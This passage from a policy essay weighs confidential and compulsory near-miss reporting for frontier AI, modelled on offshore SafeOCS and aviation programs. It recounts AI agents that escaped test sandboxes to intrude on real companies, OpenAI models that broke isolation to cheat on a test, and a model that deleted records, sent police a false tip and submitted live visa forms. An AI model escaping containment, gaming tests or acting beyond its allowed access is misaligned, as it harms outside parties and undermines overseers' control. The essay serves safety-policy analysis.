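| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
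| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July but had not reached one organization | 30 July |
| Meta | Unclear | Late July, by Irregular's account | Unclear | 5 August |
| OpenAI (Irregular test) | Unclear | Late July, by Irregular's account | Unclear | August |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Google | May | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September |
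| OpenAI (Australian Medicare portal) | June | Unclear | September | By early October |

The date for Meta comes from Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The Indian Express's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reported OpenAI's August disclosure, and Infosecurity Magazine gave the date of Anthropic's fourth. The last row is about an OpenAI agent that gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

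Anthropic took far longer to find the incidents than to report them. At least one went unnoticed for roughly three months, but Anthropic published its report six days after identifying it. California's deadline would not have made Anthropic faster, because it gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline might have made it faster, though within three days Anthropic had notified the organizations it could reach.

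These incidents were also hard to find. The first three involved six test runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. That search missed the January incident because it left out some tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the records of that incident in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said in September that it had then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported another incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model, which Anthropic has not yet assessed.

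Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, but Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal asked. According to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google had told the three companies and federal authorities. It said the incident did not warrant public disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites and pays outsiders to find its security flaws, but these three companies had not invited Google's model.

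No law clearly required Google to publish, and SB 53 probably did not require it to report the incident to California, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The same is true of Anthropic's incidents, although in one of them the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, according to Anthropic's September assessment. The July report had described access to several hundred rows of data but had not mentioned the deletions.

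The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is harder to classify under California's law, because the models broke out of isolation to cheat on a test. Lawyers could disagree about whether this was deception against OpenAI and whether it happened "outside" an evaluation. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems the closest match for all these incidents, but most of the affected companies have not been publicly named, and it is not publicly known whether any were in Europe.

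### What earlier sharing could have changed

Information spread quickly after OpenAI went public. Anthropic began its review two days later and told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular says it had notified every relevant developer by the end of the month. OpenAI published one day after linking its agents to the attack, so a private warning could hardly have been much faster, and it would have reached only the companies OpenAI chose to tell.

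The best chance to prevent the April and May intrusions came in January. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed then that a model was on the open internet, Irregular could have checked its other tests and disconnected them. But neither company knew, so an agreement to share incidents would not have helped without better monitoring. Irregular was in an unusually useful position because it could see tests for several developers, while each developer could see only its own.

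Google's silence probably did not lead to more intrusions of this kind, since Irregular says it fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. But the delay kept the public and other testing firms from learning how many developers the problem had affected, while lawmakers were already discussing what to do about it.

Irregular did not correct that impression. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company had declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had notified Google by then. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, apparently published in mid-August, said the company had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly until September. Irregular had a commercial reason to let its customers comment first, since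 a tester that reveals a client's incident may lose the client.

The companies' accounts also differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular attributes the problem to one, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. The open internet connection seems to have affected more tests than the mistaken company name did, so a developer that checked its tests only for real companies' names could have missed the larger problem.

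Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. Further analysis suggested that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic said its first analysis was weak partly because it had wanted to disclose quickly. A short deadline is still useful for warning others, but readers need a second report once the company has done the analysis. The EU code requires follow-up reports for serious incidents. Anthropic published its second report voluntarily and has hired METR to investigate independently.

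A shared analysis could also compare how different developers' models behaved in the same test. Google says its model stopped when it recognized a real company. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also recognized one but kept going. Irregular doubts that the incidents reveal anything notable about particular models, because the real company's defenses were weak enough for most leading models to get past. Irregular has the records needed to check this, but says developers and testers must agree on a framework before they share such material. Anthropic has released one record and withheld others to protect the organizations affected.

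The Medicare case leaves open the more basic question of when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, it left the Australian government unable to check its portal for about three months. If it found out only in September, the delay was another detection failure, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened it.

It is also unclear whether any developer used the Frontier Model Forum to warn the others. All four are members, but neither Anthropic's July report nor Irregular's account mentions any such warning. It is not known whether any of them filed a report in California, and outsiders cannot find out through public-records requests because such reports are exempt.

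## Would the SafeOCS design work for frontier AI?

SafeOCS's compulsory equipment reporting would probably suit frontier AI better than its voluntary near-miss program. The voluntary program publishes only combined totals. With so few frontier developers, a total could easily reveal which one had a problem, and it would come out too late to stop another developer from repeating the mistake. These are inferences from the offshore record. Many people have proposed confidential or near-miss reporting for AI, but none seems to have discussed SafeOCS.

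### Borrowing from aviation

Most proposals for confidential reporting copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration had NASA run it because people would not have trusted an agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. ASRS has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

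In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, described a report he filed with NASA after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction and he flew into airspace he had been told to avoid. NASA protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity for the violation.

ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incidents, as did the Federation of American Scientists. Both proposals drew on ASRS and on the public lists that security specialists use to track software flaws. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) that would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*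 (2026) also cites ASRS as an example.

Other proposals draw on different industries. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues looked to health care and transportation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also studied cybersecurity. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites banking rules that use near misses to manage risk. Wei and Heim compared nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, but not offshore oil. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) may come closest, since its author worked in refining and chemicals and uses examples from oil and gas.

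Wei and Heim doubted that ASRS would transfer easily to AI. NASA also runs a version for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical data. They also have almost no labor unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programs.

SafeOCS may be a closer model for frontier AI than pilot reporting in one respect, because it takes reports from companies. A pilot can describe a misheard instruction from memory, but the evidence of an AI near miss is more likely to be in a company's logs.

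### Which reports should be compulsory?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends a legal requirement to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It notes that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

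The industry prefers voluntary channels for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that a broad mandate could bury serious reports among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, but its concern about volume is reasonable. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in health care are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm.

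SafeOCS suggests a compromise, with compulsory reports for a short list of recognizable failures and voluntary reports for everything else. The offshore list covers well equipment, and an AI list could cover the barriers around a model. A developer might have to report when:

- an agent reaches a network that its test environment should have blocked;
- a monitoring system misses a violation that the developer planted to test it;
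- a command to stop an agent does not work;
- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission.

These failures would be worth reporting even if no harm followed, just as a leaking valve is worth reporting when a crew finds it in a test. But the offshore rule depends on a specification for what the equipment should do, and frontier developers do not seem to have an agreed equivalent for test environments or monitors. If each developer wrote its own, the one with the least demanding specification would have the fewest failures to report.

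The US government has begun to define incidents and near misses for AI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published in October 2026. Under these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

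Counting would still be difficult. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in two separate months. A regulator could reasonably count that as one incident, two or 20.

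Companies can also exploit loose wording. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a breach. Companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Even when reporting rules are clear, someone has to check that companies follow them. BTS could identify blowout preventer repairs missing from offshore operators' SafeOCS reports only because the same work appeared in their weekly reports to BSEE. AI developers would also need to keep records that an outsider could compare with their reports. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve.

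### Who would hold the reports?

SafeOCS keeps its reports at a transportation statistics agency that cannot fine anyone. NIST could play a similar role for AI, since it sets technical standards and does not regulate AI developers. It also knows much more about AI than a transportation statistics agency would. The October practices already create channels for reporting near misses to NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

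The White House is building a different channel. Hoefer reports that its new Super Intelligence Force has said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and has put a senior defense official in charge of designing the process. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would also require developers to disclose safety incidents, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. These channels are meant to inform the government so that it can act, and a developer would be unwise to use them to admit anything it could keep to itself. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both hold companies accountable and encourage candor, so a confidential channel would probably have to be separate from these.

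SAFE's members would run the system themselves and admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". Such a body could not fine anyone either, and it could start sooner than a new public agency. Accascina objected that SAFE had no public institution in NASA's role. He feared that members would decide what to publish with their reputations in mind, and wanted them to publish lessons by default while keeping individual reports confidential. The Center for Offshore Safety faces a similar objection.

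### Keeping reports out of court

Hoefer points out that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer, since it might show what a company knew and when. Voluntary guidance from NIST cannot stop a court from demanding such a report, so protecting it would require a law.

CIPSEA would probably already protect reports of AI near misses that a federal agency collected for statistical purposes. But Congress would have to pass an AI equivalent of the separate law that shields reports to BTS from subpoenas.

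SAFE has no such protection. A vice president at Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share (*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). That is encouraging, but he said this a week after the proposal came out. SafeOCS also had promises from large companies in its first 18 months, but it received few reports.

A commenter on Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, especially after the summer's disclosures. Congress could instead protect the report while keeping the company liable for any harm and letting courts and investigators demand the original logs. European aviation combines a duty to report with protection for the person reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites an EU regulation that covers both compulsory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details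 and does not treat honest mistakes as offenses.

This narrower protection would give a company less reason to report than immunity gives a pilot. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests also having developers pay a deposit when they join, which they would gradually get back by taking part in good faith. GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which shield companies that report early and candidly, before committing to them. A trial makes sense because legal protection alone did not bring SafeOCS enough reports when it opened.

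### What would companies send?

Offshore companies could upload their existing safety databases to SafeOCS, but AI developers may not have equivalent databases. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

Developers do have logs, and SAFE's draft would have members preserve prompts, permissions and records of what an agent did, which would help an investigator reconstruct an event. But complete logs may contain customers' data and trade secrets, and no agency could read them all. A developer could instead send its own written account with a few standard fields. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, provides a common format for such reports.

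*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends leaving out narrative text and using categories broad enough that each contains several reports. That would protect companies' identities but discard most of what engineers could learn. The SafeOCS pilot's published results had the same weakness. It would be better to collect the narratives, keep them confidential, and have the agency's staff write up the lessons.

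### Totals from a handful of companies

If SafeOCS could not safely publish its near-miss charts with 22 companies signed up, an AI version would have more trouble, because the Frontier Model Forum has only six members.

Adding more companies would help hide a frontier developer's incidents only if those companies had similar ones. SAFE would include cloud providers, businesses that use AI, and operators of critical infrastructure, but a bank's faulty customer-service agent would not disguise a model that escaped during training. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for covering more than the frontier developers anyway, citing University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

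Developers might also have less need for anonymity. Several publicly admitted to break-ins by their models in 2026, so they may care more about protecting the details of an incident than about concealing that it happened. Some might agree to let the agency publish totals that would identify them.

Even a safe total would be hard to interpret without a measure of activity. Suppose a developer finds six escapes in 141,006 test runs, as Anthropic did in its first review, and the following year finds 12 in 500,000:

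6 ÷ 141,006 × 100,000 ≈ 4.3

12 ÷ 500,000 × 100,000 = 2.4

The number of escapes doubled, but the rate fell by 44%. Even the rate could mislead, because one run may last two minutes and another several days. Hours of agent activity would be closer to the hours worked that offshore companies report, but developers may not want competitors to know how much they use their models.

An AI reporting program could do without failure rates at first, as BTS did when it compared designs of subsurface safety valves. A similar study of AI test environments could show that one kind of network control failed repeatedly, even if nobody knew how many of those controls were in use.

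### Reports that reveal too much

An AI incident report could explain how to get around a safeguard or disclose what an unreleased model can do. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, raised a similar concern about how companies could report accurately while protecting intellectual property and users' privacy.

The Frontier Model Forum lets its members use shared information for purposes such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents, but not to make their models more capable in general. It also designed its legal arrangements to comply with antitrust law. A government agency could adopt similar limits and let developers withhold the most dangerous details until they had fixed the problem.

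It would help if the agency could separate safety hazards, which companies need to hear about, from security weaknesses, which attackers could exploit. Wei and Heim draw this distinction but acknowledge that the two can overlap. In 2026, for example, the open internet connection in Irregular's tests was both a hazard that every developer needed to know about and a route into other companies' systems.

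### One near miss in two systems

The following case is invented. On Monday, 1 March 2027, developer A tests whether an agent can repair software. The agent may download approved files through a gateway that A bought from a supplier, but should not be able to reach the rest of the internet. The gateway passes on requests to any address because of a default setting. When the agent cannot find a file it needs, it discovers that it can reach other addresses and looks up a real company's server. A monitor stops the run before the agent connects to the server. Developers B and C use the same gateway.

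Under a copy of SafeOCS, Developer A must report the gateway failure. It has 30 days to notify the agency and the supplier, as an offshore operator would for a faulty valve. If the offshore deadlines apply, it has until 27 October to finish its investigation. The agency adds the failure to its annual total.

The other system works the same way but also sends rapid alerts. Developer A must file a short first notice within four business days, the deadline in SAFE's draft. The agency's staff remove A's name, check the facts with A and send an alert to developers and testing firms on the next business day. They warn that some download gateways are open to the whole internet, and advise recipients to block outgoing traffic separately and search their recent logs. B finds that its own agents got out twice in February, and C finds the same setting and changes it before anything happens.

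| Who | SafeOCS copy | With rapid alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | What failed and at which developer, by 31 March | The same, by 5 March |
| The supplier | The fault in its gateway, by 31 March | The same, by 5 March |
| Developers B and C | An annual total in 2028, if the agency can safely publish it | The type of fault and how to check for it, on 8 March |
| The regulator | That A filed a report, by 31 March | The alert, on 8 March |
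| The public | The same annual total | The alert, once the supplier has fixed the gateway |
| The company whose server the agent looked up | Nothing, unless A tells it | Nothing, unless A tells it |

The SafeOCS copy is of some use here, because the supplier hears about the fault within a month and can warn its customers. If the failure were not on the compulsory list, A might report it with its quarterly data and the supplier might never find out. But B and C should not have to depend on the supplier, which may not want to disclose a fault in its product.

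Alerts would make it harder to conceal A's identity. If an AI regulator got an automatic email about A's filing on 5 March, as BSEE would, and an alert on 8 March, it could easily connect the two. The agency sending the emails would have to delay them or send them in batches. B and C might also guess that the alert came from A's filing if the gateway had only a few customers.

An early alert could also be wrong. Anthropic revised its explanation of its models' behavior about six weeks after its first report, and the Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. The first alert should therefore cover only the fault and how to check for it. It's important to learn why the agent looked for a way out, but that can wait for the full investigation.

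The alert would be more useful if it named the gateway. An agency bound by SafeOCS's rules would probably need the supplier's consent to do so, because those rules also protect companies that are the subject of a report. The rules bind the agency rather than A, so A could still warn B and C itself, but it might not want to reveal its mistake to competitors. A new law could allow the agency to name a faulty product while concealing who reported it.

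Warning the regulator is a harder problem. If developer A had five such failures in a year, the agency would know but could not tell the regulator. Congress could end confidentiality after a set number of failures, but then a developer close to the limit would have good reason to stop reporting. GovAI's proposal for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses might work better, because it would not depend on companies' confidential reports.

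Alerts would also help answer the objection that AI changes too quickly for statistics to be useful. An annual total for 2027 might describe models that developers had already replaced. An alert about the gateway fault would still be useful, because the fault would affect the next model too. In 2026, models from four developers escaped from tests run by Irregular.

Neither system would help if A did not notice the escape. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. A four-day reporting deadline would have done little to shorten this delay of more than two months, because most of it passed before the company detected the tip.

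### Does it take a disaster?

Industries don't always need a disaster before they share safety information. The nuclear industry set up its safety institute after Three Mile Island, and SafeOCS followed Macondo, but IOGP's members were pooling accident figures 25 years before Macondo. California, New York and the European Union all passed incident reporting laws for AI without waiting for a catastrophe. The October 2026 practices followed a series of intrusions that are not known to have hurt anyone, which suggests that near misses can be enough to prompt action if the public hears about them.

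A disaster may make it easier to compel companies to report but harder to promise them confidentiality. Prosecutors and victims' families would want every document, and few politicians would want to be seen protecting the companies. The Justice Department has resisted such promises even without a disaster. According to MarineLink's *Maritime Accidents & Confidential near-miss Reporting*, the Coast Guard tried to set up a near-miss system like aviation's in the early 1990s, but the plan ended after the department objected that the government should not limit its own use of evidence of wrongdoing.

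BSEE avoided that fight because Congress had passed CIPSEA in 2002, eight years before Macondo. For AI, Congress would need to settle several things in advance:

- **The holder:** which agency keeps the reports, with its own budget so that it does not depend on payments from a regulator.
- **The protection:** which documents courts and regulators cannot use, and a clear statement that original logs are not among them.
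- **The alerts:** permission to send warnings and name faulty products. Companies would have to know this before they reported anything, because an agency that has promised to use reports only for statistics cannot change its mind later.
- **The duties:** the list of compulsory failures, and how long developers must keep the records that would reveal them.

The agency would also need time to recruit companies and work out how to combine their data. SafeOCS took about six years to get from the first agreement to published results from its voluntary program.
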